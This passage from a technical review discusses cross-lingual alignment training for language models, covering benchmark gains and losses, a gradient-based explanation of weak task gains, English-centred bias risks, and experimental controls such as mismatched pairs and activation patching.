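| Token alignment only | −20 to −6 points | −9 to +1 points |
| All three | +10 to +13 points | −4 to −1 points |

The ranges cover the four language pairs. For topic classification, the gain clearly came from aligning sentences, since training on the same text without alignment gave almost no gain. For part-of-speech tagging, training on the text alone gave the largest gain, and adding both kinds of alignment turned that gain into a loss.

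When the whole encoder was trained on the task, sentence alignment alone changed topic accuracy by at most one point, so its earlier benefit nearly disappeared. Measures of alignment did not reliably predict which models would improve, although cosine similarity mostly changed by less than 0.02, partly because some pairs were already close.

Veitsman and colleagues explain this by comparing gradients. A gradient lists how much a loss would change with each of the model's weights. If g₁ is the gradient of the alignment loss and g₂ that of the task loss, a small alignment step of size η changes the task loss by about

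−η × (g₁ · g₂)

The two gradients were often nearly at right angles, especially when one objective concerned sentences and the other concerned words. Their dot product is then close to 0, so a step that brings languages together has almost no effect on task performance. The study used a small encoder that writes no reasoning, and a model like Qwen3 would probably give different numbers. Still, near-perpendicular gradients are a plausible reason why Llama's retrieval accuracy could rise by 34 points and its F1 by only 1.5.

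### What alignment can cost

Pulling the model too strongly towards English makes it less accurate. On MGSM, Qwen3-4B scored 78.61 percent with λ = 0.25 and 78.27 with λ = 0.5, but 75.83 with λ = 0.75 and 69.25 with λ = 1. The last score is almost five points below the base model's. Low-resource languages lost the most accuracy on the hard problems. On AIME 2024, Telugu accuracy was 5.67 percent before training, 29.67 with λ = 0.5 and 3.00 with λ = 1.

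Performance may also fall in languages outside the training data. In Spanish, German and Russian, Qwen3-8B averaged 87.52 percent on MGSM before training, 85.60 after ordinary fine-tuning and 86.43 with SOLAR. Across both model sizes and all four benchmarks, models trained with SOLAR scored below the base model in seven of eight cases. Ordinary fine-tuning caused most of the drop, and alignment usually recovered a little of it.

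Liu and Niehues found that alignment can hurt performance on longer texts. When Llama had to extract names and write them in a structured format, aligning Danish and Swedish with English raised F1 by 1.0 points in those two languages. But F1 fell by 1.0 points in the languages with training data for the task, mainly because of a 2.2-point drop in Chinese. They suspect that aligning single sentences interferes with longer sequences. Their alternating training steps also double the computation, though developers can train the alignment separately and merge it into an existing model.

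Training a model to agree across languages could make it lose local knowledge, though this remains untested. He and colleagues warn that an English pivot may carry English-centred assumptions into other languages, and their benchmarks can't detect this because every question has the same correct answer in all languages. The formula for consistency optimization shows how it could happen. Suppose someone asks which side of the road to drive on. In Swahili, the model says left with a probability of 0.7, which is right for Kenya and Tanzania. In English, it says right with a probability of 0.9. With β = 1, multiplying the two languages' probabilities for each answer gives 0.07 for left and 0.27 for right, so after training the model would answer "right" in Swahili with a probability of 0.79.

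### Separating alignment from extra data

The minimum control is a model trained on the same examples for the same number of steps, but without the alignment loss. SOLAR includes this control. Liu and Niehues's slot-filling baseline was not trained on the parallel sentences, so their comparison can't separate the effect of alignment from that of additional text. Another of their results partly addresses this problem. When they aligned Arabic, Spanish, Russian and Chinese instead of the five weak languages, F1 in the 15 other languages rose by only 0.2. Extra alignment steps alone are therefore not enough, but training on more Swahili or Welsh text could still have helped.

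A stricter control would keep the alignment loss but mismatch the pairs, for example by training the Swahili response to the mango question to resemble the English response to a different problem. If accuracy rose as much as with true pairs, the gain would come from a general pull towards English or from a side effect of the extra loss. SOLAR's experiments with other pivot languages show that the target language matters, but each pair still contained responses to the same problem.

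If better matching across languages caused the improvement, the questions that gained a match should also be the ones that gained a correct answer. After training, researchers can check this within each language by repeating the retrieval test on new questions, with near-copies as candidates. Every method compared needs the same number of attempts at choosing its settings, using questions that don't count towards the final score.

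Activation patching could show whether the gain comes from how the aligned model represents the question or from the reasoning that follows. Researchers would start with two models that differ only in the alignment loss, and copy the ordinary model's hidden states for the question into the aligned model before it starts to reason. If the aligned model's advantage disappears, the gain depended on its representation of the question; otherwise, it came from the later reasoning. Researchers would also have to copy states in the other direction to check how much damage patching itself does, because hidden states from one model may not work well in another, even a closely related one.
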